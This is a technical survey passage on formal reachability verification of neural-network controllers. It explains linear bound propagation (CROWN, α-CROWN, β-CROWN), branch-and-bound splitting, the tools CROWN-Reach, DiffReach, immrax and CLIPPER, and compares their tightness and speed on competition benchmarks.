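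## Linear bounds and branch-and-bound: CROWN-Reach, immrax and CLIPPER

POLAR gives every neuron a polynomial that can have thousands of terms. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each control input with only two linear functions of the state, one from below and one from above. For a plant with 12 state variables, that is 26 numbers per control input. A graphics processor can compute these bounds for thousands of sets at once, so a tool can compensate for coarse bounds by splitting the state set into smaller ones. CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, is part of CROWN-Reach, immrax and several newer tools, which differ mainly in how they combine its bounds with the plant's dynamics.

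### Substituting backwards

CROWN first encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU neuron with input z, the upper line is the top edge of NNV's triangle, and the lower line can be az for any slope a between 0 and 1.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to combine these lines. To find an upper bound, the algorithm works from the output back to the input:

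1. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last layer's neurons.
2. It replaces each neuron with one of its lines, using the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. It replaces the neurons' inputs with the weights and constants applied to the layer before, and collects the terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the state variables remain.
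5. It finds the largest value of the resulting linear function over the box of states, by taking each variable at whichever end of its range gives more.

We can try this on the two-neuron controller u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with the plant x′ = u and x in [−1, 1]. The next state is x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is always 0. For the upper bound, ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient, so we replace it with its lower line, ax. ReLU(−x) has a positive coefficient, so we replace it with its upper line, −0.5x + 0.5. This gives (0.5 − a)x + 0.5, so the next state is at most 0.5 + |0.5 − a|.

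The lines depend on each neuron's input range [l, u], which the algorithm has to compute first. Running the same procedure with that neuron as the output gives the tightest range of the simple methods. Each run takes about as long as computing a gradient, because it makes one backward pass through the network.

### Choosing the slopes

As with Reach-LP, the result can depend heavily on the slope of the lower line. The table compares three slopes for x in [−1, 1].

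| Slope a of the lower line | Range of ReLU(x) | Next state, Example A | Next state, two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 0 |

The best slope is 0 for the network's output alone, 1 for the loop in Example A, and 0.5 for the two-neuron loop. A tool that chooses slopes based only on the network can therefore choose a poor slope for the loop. A common rule is to minimize the area between the two lines, but in this example the area is the same for every slope, so the rule does not identify the best one.

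α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and repeats. Since every intermediate choice is sound, it can stop at any time. Akinwande and colleagues describe the results as competitive with those of linear programming. In the two-neuron loop the best slope gives 0.5, which is also the optimum of the linear program with triangles.

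Smooth activation functions leave a similar choice. In Example B, the lower line joins the endpoints of tanh, and any tangent can be the upper line. With the tangent at 1, the next state lies in about [0.122, 0.366]. With the tangent at 0.8, it lies in about [0.136, 0.366], which is the exact range.

### Splitting boxes and neurons

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. MILP solvers also use this strategy, called branch-and-bound, but they solve a linear program for each part instead of computing linear bounds. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, processes tens of thousands of parts at a time on a graphics processor.

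One way to branch is to cut the box of inputs in half. Cutting the longest side is simple but can waste effort on a variable that hardly affects the bound. α,β-CROWN can instead multiply the length of each side by the absolute value of that variable's coefficient in the current linear bound, and cut the side with the largest product. If x₁ has a range of 10 and a coefficient of 0.01, and x₂ has a range of 1 and a coefficient of 2, the products are 0.1 and 2, so it cuts x₂.

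The other way is to split an unstable neuron into an active and an inactive case. Plain bound propagation limits the benefit because it ignores the condition that defines each case. In the two-neuron loop, suppose ReLU(x) is active. Then ReLU(x) = x, and the next state is at most x − x − 0.5x + 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5x. The maximum of this bound over [−1, 1] is 1, at x = −1, where the neuron is inactive.

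β-CROWN brings the condition back with a multiplier. Since x ≥ 0 in the active case, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the bound, so the result stays sound. With β = 0.5 the two terms in x cancel and the bound falls from 1 to 0.5. The program optimizes these multipliers together with the slopes.

### CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, bounds the network with CROWN or α-CROWN and encloses the plant's motion with Flow*. Its developers are still preparing a paper on the algorithm but outline it in the 2026 competition report. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool combines the linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models. If the state is written as a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder, it can be substituted into the linear functions that bound the control. The control then depends on the same variables as the state, so the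 two can partly cancel.

Shen and Chou, by contrast, write that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert the Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN, which loses dependencies. Both accounts could be right, because a tool can enclose the state in a box to compute the linear bounds and then substitute the original Taylor model into them.

Even then, the box makes the bounds looser. Suppose x₁ = ζ and x₂ = −ζ + 0.1η, with ζ and η in [−1, 1], and a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The sum lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and two parallel lines with slope 0.5 enclose the neuron's output in a band 0.05 wide. Over the box around these states, the sum ranges over [−2.1, 2.1], and the band is 1.05 wide. Substituting the Taylor model into the bounds preserves the output's dependence on the state, but the band is still 21 times as wide.

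CROWN-Reach also splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel. It computes the network bounds on a GPU and the Taylor models on CPU cores. In the 2026 competition, it split each benchmark's initial set using a uniform grid chosen for that benchmark. The quadrotor benchmark required 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. In the navigation benchmark, where a robot must get past an obstacle, a controller with ordinary training required 640 pieces, while one trained to withstand disturbed inputs required 25.

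### Linear bounds as Taylor models: DiffReach

Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, never encloses the state in a box. A Taylor model with only linear terms has the form c + Az plus an interval, which is equivalent to two linear bounds with the same slope. DiffReach therefore makes CROWN use one slope for both bounds, so the plant analysis can use the result directly as a Taylor model.

CROWN accepts only boxes as inputs, so DiffReach adds a layer in front of the network. This layer computes the state c + Az + r from the initial variables z and the remainder r, both of which range over boxes. In the example above, CROWN would then find the correct range of [−0.1, 0.1] for x₁ + x₂.

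Requiring the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope limits the choice of bounds. In Example A, the narrowest band between parallel lines has slope 0.5 and gives a next state in [−1, 0.5], the same as the zonotope method. Parallel lines with slope 1 give the exact range, [−1, 0], but the band is twice as wide, and its error can no longer cancel against other terms.

Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on 128 random initial sets over ten steps. They compared it with CROWN, applied to all the steps jointly, on a discrete-time plant modelled by a network with random weights and three layers of 96 neurons. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. On a continuous-time quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much looser and became infinite in up to 95 per cent of cases. This comparison used immrax's interval propagation and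 did not test its newer polytope method.

The speed makes it practical to tighten the sets by repeating the analysis:

| Refinement | Volume | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.94 | 0.0021 |
| Eight pieces | 27.56 | 0.0048 |
| 20 gradient steps | 18.18 | 0.1084 |

Splitting into eight pieces reduced the set's volume by 70 per cent and took about twice as long. Gradient steps produced an even smaller set but took over 20 times as long as splitting.

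DiffReach also handled a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. An analysis of 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the range of 100,000 simulated runs. In the long-horizon tests on the continuous-time quadrotor, however, 42 per cent of the runs ended with infinite sets. Splitting the three angles reduced this to 24 per cent.

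Because every operation in DiffReach has a gradient, the size of the reachable sets can be part of the training objective. Shen and Chou trained models and controllers this way for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The sets became much tighter and performance fell only slightly. They also used the sets to plan the block-pushing robot's actions, including on real hardware. The guarantees for these plans hold for the learned model of the block's motion, and extending them to the real block would require a bound on the model's error.

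### One trajectory for a whole box: immrax

CROWN-Reach and DiffReach alternate between analyzing the network and analyzing the plant. immrax instead builds a larger differential equation that tracks a box containing the system's possible states. If the plant has n state variables, the new equation has 2n, a lower and an upper bound for each original variable. A single solution of this equation encloses every run of the original loop.

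A state can leave a box only through one of its faces, so the method moves each lower bound at the smallest velocity the closed-loop system can have along that coordinate anywhere on the corresponding face. It moves each upper bound at the largest velocity on the opposite face. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) writes both rules with a single function, called a decomposition function, by swapping the lower and upper corners in its arguments. CROWN supplies linear bounds on the network over the current box.

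If the controller in Example A acts continuously, the closed loop is x′ = −ReLU(x). Suppose we use only the network's output range. For x in [−1, 1], the control lies in [−1, 0], so the lower bound moves down at speed 1 and the upper bound stays still. After one second the enclosure is [−2, 1], which is as loose as the one from interval arithmetic.

With linear bounds, the tool can evaluate the control on each face separately. At the lower end, x = −1, the upper line for ReLU is 0, so the lower bound doesn't move. At the upper end, the lower line with slope 1 gives a velocity of −x, so the upper bound decays to e⁻¹, or about 0.368. The enclosure [−1, 0.368] is exact. If the lower line had slope 0, the upper bound would have stayed at 1. immrax's interval version uses this face-by-face method, which comes from Jafarpour and colleagues.

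With more than one variable, boxes bring back the wrapping effect. If the plant rotates the state, the box grows continuously by a factor of about 535 per full turn, which is also the limit for repeated boxing as its steps get smaller.

The polytope version lets the faces turn over time. For a linear plant x′ = Ax, if a face's direction c follows c′ = −Aᵀc, then c·x stays constant along every run, so the faces turn with the set and add no over-approximation. For a nonlinear loop, immrax linearizes around a central run and gives CROWN's upper and lower bounds the same slope, so it can combine the linear part of the controller with the linearized plant. It then moves the faces outwards to account for the remaining errors.

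Both versions need little more than an ordinary solver for differential equations. *immrax* (2024) presents the tool as a parallel and differentiable framework and applies it to reachability and robust controller design. In the 2026 competition, the interval version proved the cruise-control property in 0.12 seconds, and the polytope version handled the tool's other benchmarks. The theory assumes that the larger equation is solved exactly, so a fully rigorous proof would also have to bound the solver's error.

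In the competition, immrax analysed only controllers that act continuously, which can change whether a property holds. On the single pendulum, the angle must be at most 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control, the property is false because a run from the upper corner of the initial set is still outside the safe range at half a second. Akinwande and colleagues found that it is also false for the Euler model. The immrax result for attitude control is unclear, because Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their results but write in the text that immrax verified it.

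### The closed loop as one function

In discrete time, the plant's update rule is a formula, as the network is, so α,β-CROWN can bound the two together. It needs only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each operation in the formula. For example, if x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, which gives xy ≥ mx + ly − lm, a linear lower bound on the product.

Li and colleagues show how to bound one step of a loop this way and repeat the calculation for a run of any length. Their tutorial focuses more on a different kind of proof, which covers unlimited time without computing reachable sets. This proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step, the state must approach the target. In Example B, we can use V(x) = x². The next state x − tanh(x) has the same sign as x but is closer to 0,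 so V decreases from every starting state except 0.

Proving such a decrease by computer is difficult near the target, where V hardly changes and even slightly loose bounds spoil the proof. One of the tutorial's examples therefore requires only that the next value of V be less than 0.9V + 0.000001. This forces V down towards 0.00001 but doesn't guarantee that it goes any lower.

The other difficulty is that the verifier works on boxes, while the argument requires a region that no run can leave. This region is usually the set of states where V is at most some limit ρ, which is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore take a box around the region and check that, at every state in the box, either V exceeds ρ or V decreases. α,β-CROWN can bound both alternatives at once.

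They also use the verifier to plan control inputs. The total cost of an input sequence is another formula, and lower bounds on it show how far the cost of the best sequence found so far can be from the optimum.

### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, also puts the plant and the network into one formula, but it can split the problem in places where α,β-CROWN's input splitting cannot. For the plant, it starts from OvertPoly's grid, which has a lower and an upper value at each point, and replaces the grid with one linear function below and one above. These functions can have any slopes, because CLIPPER shifts the lower one below all the lower values and the upper one above all the upper values. It can therefore improve the slopes by following a gradient, as α-CROWN does.

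Suppose we bound x² on [−1, 1] using grid points at −1, 0 and 1, with upper values 1, 0 and 1 and lower values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. The constant bounds are −0.25 and 1, a gap of 1.25. If we split the interval at 0, the linear bounds on the right half are x − 0.25 and x, a gap of only 0.25.

By default, CLIPPER encloses the state in a box after every step. If a check fails at some step, CLIPPER substitutes the linear bounds backwards through all the earlier steps to the initial state. Like OVERT's many-step version, this keeps the dependencies between variables and between time steps, but it still needs the boxes as the ranges over which the linear bounds are computed.

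If this is still too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the state at any step of the run. Suppose a car's heading at step 15 is the sum of two initial variables, each in [−0.1, 0.1]. The heading's interval is then 0.4 wide, which is too wide to bound the plant's cosine tightly. Splitting the heading at 0 gives two pieces, each 0.2 wide. Splitting the initial set to get the same width requires cutting both variables, which gives four pieces. CLIPPER scores each possible split by how strongly the final bound depends on the quantity being split, then chooses the split with the highest score.

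Akinwande and colleagues tested the main design choices separately. In the first three rows of the table, all versions adjust their slopes for 50 gradient steps and none splits. In the remaining rows, each version splits until it has 96 pieces.

| Test | Time (seconds) | Volume (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle at step 15, one relaxation for each plant function | 12.4 | 4.07 |
| Same, term by term with OVERT's bounds | 88.3 | 1.23 |
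| Same, term by term with CROWN's bounds | 88.0 | 1.21 |
| Unicycle, splits at any step | 107.9 | 5.40 |
| Unicycle, splits of the initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 |
| Attitude control, splits at any step | 2,619 | 0.271 |
| Attitude control, splits of the initial set only | 2,272 | 0.453 |

Relaxing the plant term by term, with separate bounds for the cosine and for its product with the speed, gave sets 3.3 times tighter but took seven times as long. CLIPPER uses the faster method and relies on splitting to recover the precision. This may well be a better use of time, but the tests don't compare the two approaches at equal run times.

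Splitting during the run made the final sets 1.4 times smaller by volume on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control. Because these volumes are in four and six dimensions, the average side became only about 8 per cent shorter. The runs also took 15 to 25 per cent longer for the same number of pieces.

Neuron splitting is one of CLIPPER's two kinds of split, but CLIPPER never used it on any of the competition's problems. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. The tests therefore don't show how well neuron splitting works.

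Akinwande and colleagues also tested a much larger controller, an emergency braking system that works from camera images. A second network generates each image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random values. In a 2025 study, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and 3,868 of these remained undecided.

CLIPPER's analysis settled 1,116 of the undecided cells. A short calculation that ignores the network is enough to settle 1,105 of them, because drag alone slows the car enough to stop it in time. Bounding the network settled only 11 more. The image experiments took 120 hours on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need splits on neurons as well, but CLIPPER's scoring rule did not select any neuron splits here either.

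## How tight and how fast the methods are

Example A is small enough to work through by hand with almost every method. Its plant is x′ = u, its controller is u = −ReLU(x), and its initial set is [−1, 1]. The table lists the next set that each method computes, roughly from tightest to loosest.

| Method | Next set |
|---|---|
| True set | [−1, 0] |
| Star sets that share factors between state and control (NNV with a linear plant) | [−1, 0] |
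| Constrained and hybrid zonotopes | [−1, 0] |
| Mixed-integer programs (OVERT, OvertPoly) | [−1, 0] |
| Reach-SDP | [−1, 0] |
| DeepNNC, if its Lipschitz constant is valid | [−1, 0], up to its tolerance |
| CLIPPER, with the best slopes | [−1, 0] |
| Linear bounds with slopes chosen for the network alone (Reach-LP, CROWN-Reach) | between [−1, 0] and [−1, 1] |
| POLAR-Express, degree 8 | [−1, 0.137] |
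| POLAR-Express, degree 2 | [−1, 0.25] |
| CORA, parabola | [−1, 0.25] |
| Sherlock, quadratic fit | [−1.16, 0.145] |
| Symbolic zonotopes, DiffReach | [−1, 0.5] |
| ReachNN, degree 2 with 200 cells | [−1.258, 0.258] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 1] |
| NNV, when it hands state and control separately to CORA | [−2, 1] |
| JuliaReach | [−2, 1.5] |

Verisig is missing from the comparison because it needs differentiable activation functions, and immrax is missing because it analyses a controller that acts continuously. For that controller, immrax's enclosure [−1, 0.368] is exact.

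The table shows how much precision each method loses at a single ReLU neuron and whether it keeps the dependency between state and control. It is a poor guide to performance on larger problems, because with one state variable there is no wrapping effect, and with one neuron the triangle relaxation happens to be exact. JuliaReach comes last in the table, but it was the fastest of the three tools that proved the competition's cruise-control property for a controller with a fixed control step. The cars in that problem start more than 26 metres outside the unsafe distance, so a loose enclosure may be good enough.

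### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two tools uses the same dynamics, initial set, specification and hardware for both. In published comparisons, at least one of these often differs.

The docking problem shows how much the initial set matters. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported proofs from three tools for a spacecraft whose position starts between 24 and 26 in each coordinate, with a fixed velocity. In the competition's version, the starting positions range from 70 to 106 and the starting velocities vary too. No tool has verified that version, although it lasts 40 control steps instead of 120.

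Replacing the differential equation with Euler's rule can change the correct answer. In the 2026 competition, all three tools that hold the control constant between readings proved that TORA with a tanh output reaches its goal. Akinwande and colleagues found that sampled runs of the Euler version miss the goal, so a tool that fails to prove the goal for that version is right. The cart oscillates on a spring, and each half-second Euler step multiplies the size of a free oscillation by √1.25, which makes it about three times too large after ten steps.

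Specifications can also change to suit the tools. The competition includes an aircraft collision-avoidance problem in which the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the property should hold for every choice. The tools were used to check only two rules, which always pick either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For three of the four starting climb rates, the second rule leads to a violation, so the original property is false. For the fourth, the proofs cover only these two rules.

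The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) includes GoTube, whose enclosures hold only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. GoTube runs faster at lower confidence levels, so its times are not directly comparable with those of sound tools.

Running times depend on several other choices:

- **Hand-tuned parameters.** JuliaReach's error tolerance in the 2026 competition ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. CORA's developers also tuned their parameters for every benchmark. The reported times leave out the hours someone spent finding these settings.
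- **Splitting.** A tool can make up for loose enclosures by analysing more pieces, and its running time then depends on how many processor cores share the work.
- **Programming language.** JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues timed the first run and got 17 to 20 seconds on nearly all the small problems, with memory allocation taking the largest share. On TORA with a sigmoid controller they measured 19.5 seconds, compared with 0.15 in the 2026 competition for the same initial set and goal. The hardware, settings and software version differ too, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from start-up work.
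- **Falsification.** CORA and CROWN-Reach look for a violating simulation before they try to prove anything. The time for a "falsified" verdict can therefore reflect a lucky sample and reveal nothing about the enclosures.

### POLAR-Express against six tools in 2023

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with Verisig 2.0, NNV, CORA, JuliaReach, RINO and a simple combination of α,β-CROWN with Flow*. RINO encloses the plant's motion with polynomials in time with interval coefficients, and requires differentiable activation functions. The main table has 29 problems. Of these, 24 come from six small plants, each with four controllers that use different activation functions, and the other five are control loops with up to 12 state variables.

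POLAR-Express gave a definite answer on all 29. CORA did so on 25 of the 28 it attempted, JuliaReach on 18 of 28, Verisig 2.0 on 13 of 17 and RINO on 12 of 17. The combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* managed two of 29, and NNV none. These are times in seconds for five of the problems, with POLAR-Express using 12 threads:

| Problem and controller | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
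|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid | 0.5 | 24 | 2.7 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown | 10 |
| Docking, tanh | 46 | unknown | 34 | 37 | crashed |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 8.6 | unknown | 1.9 | 20 | 121 |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 529 | unknown | unsound | unknown | crashed |

The paper's claim to the best overall efficiency and tightness is fair as an average, but CORA was faster on docking and over four times as fast on attitude control. One tool's developers tuned all the others. They tried to make every tool produce similar sets and then compared only the times, which is sensible, but the other tools' developers might have found better settings.

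The paper shows set sizes only in plots. On the small plants, Verisig 2.0's sets are as tight as those of POLAR-Express, while the sets from NNV and from α,β-CROWN with Flow* are often much larger. Loose sets also slow the analysis, because the plant tool needs more computation to handle them. α,β-CROWN is fast on its own, but with Flow* it took 1,806 seconds on cruise control and returned "unknown".

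CROWN-Reach uses the same two components but combines the linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models. In 2026 it proved the competition's attitude-control property in 3.2 seconds, whereas the simple combination had failed after 583 seconds on a loop with a controller of the same size. The hardware and settings also differed, but the results fit the general pattern that a good network verifier is of little use if the analysis loses the link between state and control.

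Wang and colleagues also reported soundness problems in CORA. On the quadrotor, its enclosures did not contain the simulated runs. On one of the three-variable plants, both its enclosures and its simulations differed from those of the other tools, so the cause there may have been how the problem was entered rather than the set computation. The 2026 competition report mentions no such problem.

### The 2026 competition

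In the competition, each team tunes its own tool and the organizers run all of them on one server with a 64-core processor. The organizers say they do not aim to rank the tools. The published server specification lists no graphics processor, which may have slowed CROWN-Reach and immrax, since both can use one.

The table shows proof times in seconds from the results of Sasaki and colleagues, with the number of pieces in parentheses where reported.

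| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh output | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
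| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 (recursive splitting) | 135 (640) | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | no result |

The three tools never give contradictory verdicts, and all three report that the airplane problem and the double pendulum with the more robust controller violate their properties. Because the tools use such different algorithms, this agreement is some evidence that the verdicts are correct, although CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both rely on Taylor models.

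On the easier problems, every tool finishes within about ten seconds, and ranking them by speed would mostly reflect software engineering. JuliaReach's double-pendulum proof took 40 minutes in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026 on the same hardware, after its developers rewrote their libraries. A threefold difference in runtime between two tools is therefore little evidence about their algorithms.

The larger gaps are more informative, but parallel processing complicates even these. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach was 12 times as fast as JuliaReach while analysing three times as many pieces, but parallel processing could explain the whole gap. CROWN-Reach used about 19 seconds of processor time per piece if it kept all 64 cores busy, while JuliaReach used about 11 if it ran its pieces one after another, as it did on TORA.

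Proofs on smaller initial sets may cover very little of the required volume. CORA's CartPole proof covers 40 per cent of the required range in each of four variables, which is less than 3 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor property if each of the six uncertain variables has a range of 0.008 instead of 0.8, which leaves a trillionth of the required volume.

immrax does not fit in the table because it analysed the loops with continuous control. Besides cruise control, it proved both of TORA's goal properties in 0.04 seconds each, and navigation with the robust controller in 33 seconds using 225 pieces. These times are impressive, but they do not answer the question the other tools answered.

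It is still unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the attitude control benchmark. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) list the result as falsified in a table but describe it as verified in the text. They also name attitude control as one of two problems on which immrax's result differed from the other tools' results, which supports the table. However, the benchmark's description gives the aim as showing that the specification does not hold, so someone could have recorded a successful proof as a falsification.

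NNV still took part in the 2025 competition. Neither the 2026 competition nor the discrete-time test below includes NNV, POLAR-Express or Verisig, so how they compare with the current tools is unknown.

### The discrete-time test of CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues turned the competition's problems into Euler models and compared six tools on one workstation with a graphics processor. They disabled the search for violating runs, so the reported times cover only the computation of sets. They also checked the other tools' settings against those used in the competition. Settings can affect tightness. With general default settings, CORA had reached the same verdicts but produced larger sets.

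CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and the mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify four each. These counts include problems whose property is false, where a tool only had to compute usable sets. CLIPPER proved the property in six problems, CORA in five, immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify in three each, and CROWN-Reach in one. CLIPPER's one-proof lead over CORA comes from the attitude control problem.

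The table gives times in seconds for the most informative problems.

| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | inconclusive |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | 20 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard training | 865 | 265 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
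| Navigation, robust training | 106 | 7.4 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Airplane (property is false) | 14.6 | inconclusive | 61 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor, docking | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Of the three comparisons, only this one measures tightness with a number, the volume of the last set. CORA's set was the smallest on six problems, CLIPPER's on two, and immrax's and CROWN-Reach's on one each. CLIPPER reports boxes, which grow when the plant rotates the state. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is why CORA does better on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading turns. immrax also used boxes in this test, but in the competition it verified the navigation problem with the robust controller by using polytopes whose faces can turn.

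Akinwande and colleagues report surprisingly weak results for CORA and CROWN-Reach. In the competition, CORA had verified the attitude control benchmark in 5.2 seconds and the quadrotor in 33, and CROWN-Reach had verified cruise control in 2.9 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to the computation its sets require in higher dimensions, but its competition results make this explanation doubtful.

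Different dynamics cannot explain all of this. In cruise control, the gap between a car's acceleration and its commanded value is multiplied by 0.8 at each step under Euler's rule and by 0.82 under the differential equation. It seems more likely that the tools lost precision when the team adapted them to a new kind of model. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so the team had to change its source code. CORA crashed on cruise control with its competition setting and had to run with a lower limit on the number of generators. The test is good evidence that CLIPPER works well on discrete models, but weaker evidence that the other tools work poorly on them.

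### Why the order changes from problem to problem

**Activation functions** determine which tools can run and affect how fast they are. Verisig 2.0 and RINO need smooth functions, while OvertPoly and OVERTVerify need ReLU. Among the tools that accept both, the effect on speed varies. POLAR-Express is much faster with ReLU than with tanh, but on one of the two-variable plants where Wang and colleagues compared the two functions, CORA took 6.7 seconds with ReLU and 3.2 with tanh.

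JuliaReach's results on TORA show a much larger gap between controllers, but the activation function may be the least important of several differences between them. JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 pieces for the ReLU controller and did not split it for the other two. The ReLU controller has 300 hidden neurons instead of 60, its initial set is several times as wide, and it has to satisfy a different property for 20 seconds instead of five. One of the other two controllers also has ReLU neurons in its hidden layers and uses tanh only at the output.

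**State dimension** matters most to tools that rely on splitting. The quadrotor has six uncertain variables, so halving the range of each would give 64 pieces. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces, with eight slices in each of three variables and two in a fourth. CORA's polynomial zonotopes describe the curved set without dividing it, and the report mentions no splitting for CORA's quadrotor proof.

Dimension isn't the only thing that makes a problem hard. CORA failed on the double pendulum, which has only four state variables. Its equations contain fractions with trigonometric functions in the denominator, and all four variables start in a range 0.3 wide. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach split this set of initial states into small pieces, on which simple approximations are accurate. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds, and the report mentions no splitting there either. The reversed order may come from CORA's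 settings as much as from its algorithm, since CORA did split sets in the navigation problem.

The width of the initial set affects each tool differently. With JuliaReach's linear polynomials, the error terms grow roughly with the square of the width, which is why the quadrotor proof fails on the full initial set but works on one a hundred times narrower. Higher-order sets work with wider initial sets but take more time and memory.

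Errors can compound at every control step, so the number of steps matters. CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 steps, compared with 50 for cruise control. If a tool makes the set 1 per cent too wide at every step, the set will be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500. CartPole also requires unusual precision, because the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero during the last two seconds.

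Docking has only 40 steps and a linear plant, yet both JuliaReach and CORA failed on it. Sasaki and colleagues blame its nonlinear speed limit. That is consistent with JuliaReach's failure, since the tool loses precision when it compares the enclosure with the limit, but CORA's enclosures grew without bound before the limit came into play. The width of the initial set is a better explanation for CORA's failure, because CORA solved the version with the much smaller set in 2023.

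**Controller training** can matter more than the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers are the same size and control the same plant from the same initial set, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of disturbed inputs instead of single points. CORA was about 180 times as fast on the robust controller, taking 2.3 seconds instead of 412. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for the robust controller. In the discrete-time test, CLIPPER was eight times as fast on the robust controller and CORA was 36 times as fast. A controller whose output changes little over a small set keeps neighbouring runs close together, so the enclosures stay small and the tools need fewer pieces.

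### The largest problems so far

Every controller in the competition has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest is the docking controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, and no tool has proved its property for the full initial set. The largest controller with a complete proof is the unicycle's, which has 500 neurons in a single layer. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and the most outputs, six. Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures "fairly simple" and note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation.

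The plants in all three comparisons have at most twelve state variables. Some developers have tested their own tools on larger problems, such as DiffReach on one with 72 variables, but nobody has run the competing tools on those problems. CLIPPER's braking system works from camera images and has a far larger network, but most of the progress on that system came from a calculation that ignored the network.

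Neither network size nor plant dimension alone is a reliable guide to which systems the methods can handle. CORA took 12 times as long on the standard navigation controller as on the 12-variable quadrotor, even though the navigation controller has only 128 hidden neurons and its plant has only four state variables.

### Rounding errors and conversions

Soundness proofs use exact arithmetic, but programs round after nearly every operation, so a tool that is sound in theory can return a set that is slightly too small.

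JuliaReach and Flow* aim to guard against rounding errors when they analyse the plant, and Verisig, Sherlock, ReachNN, POLAR-Express and CROWN-Reach use Flow* for at least part of their analysis. Protection in the plant analysis does not automatically extend to the part of a tool that bounds the network. OVERT's guarantee does not cover rounding errors, and immrax's does not cover the error of its equation solver. CLIPPER's soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the competition report describes no safeguard for CORA.

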